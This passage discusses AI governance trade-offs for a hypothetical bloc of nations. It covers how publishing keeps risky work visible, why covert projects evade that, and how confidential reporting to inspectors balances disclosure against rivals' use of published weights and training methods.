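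Openness keeps risky work visible mainly when the people doing it are willing to disclose it. Reuters could trace distillation through Chinese papers because the researchers had chosen to describe it. People on a covert project can read others' papers without publishing their own. The project may still need suppliers and staff, and whistleblowers may talk, but those clues don't depend on the bloc publishing its training methods.

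Confidential reporting offers a better balance for developers inside the bloc, because inspectors can learn about a new method or a dangerous test result without making it public. Members would have to trust rival governments not to use the reports in their own programmes, and the system would not cover a non-member that refused to report. That non-member could still use anything the bloc published, so the bloc has the most reason to withhold the weights of strong models and efficient training methods, and much less reason to withhold its data centres' locations.
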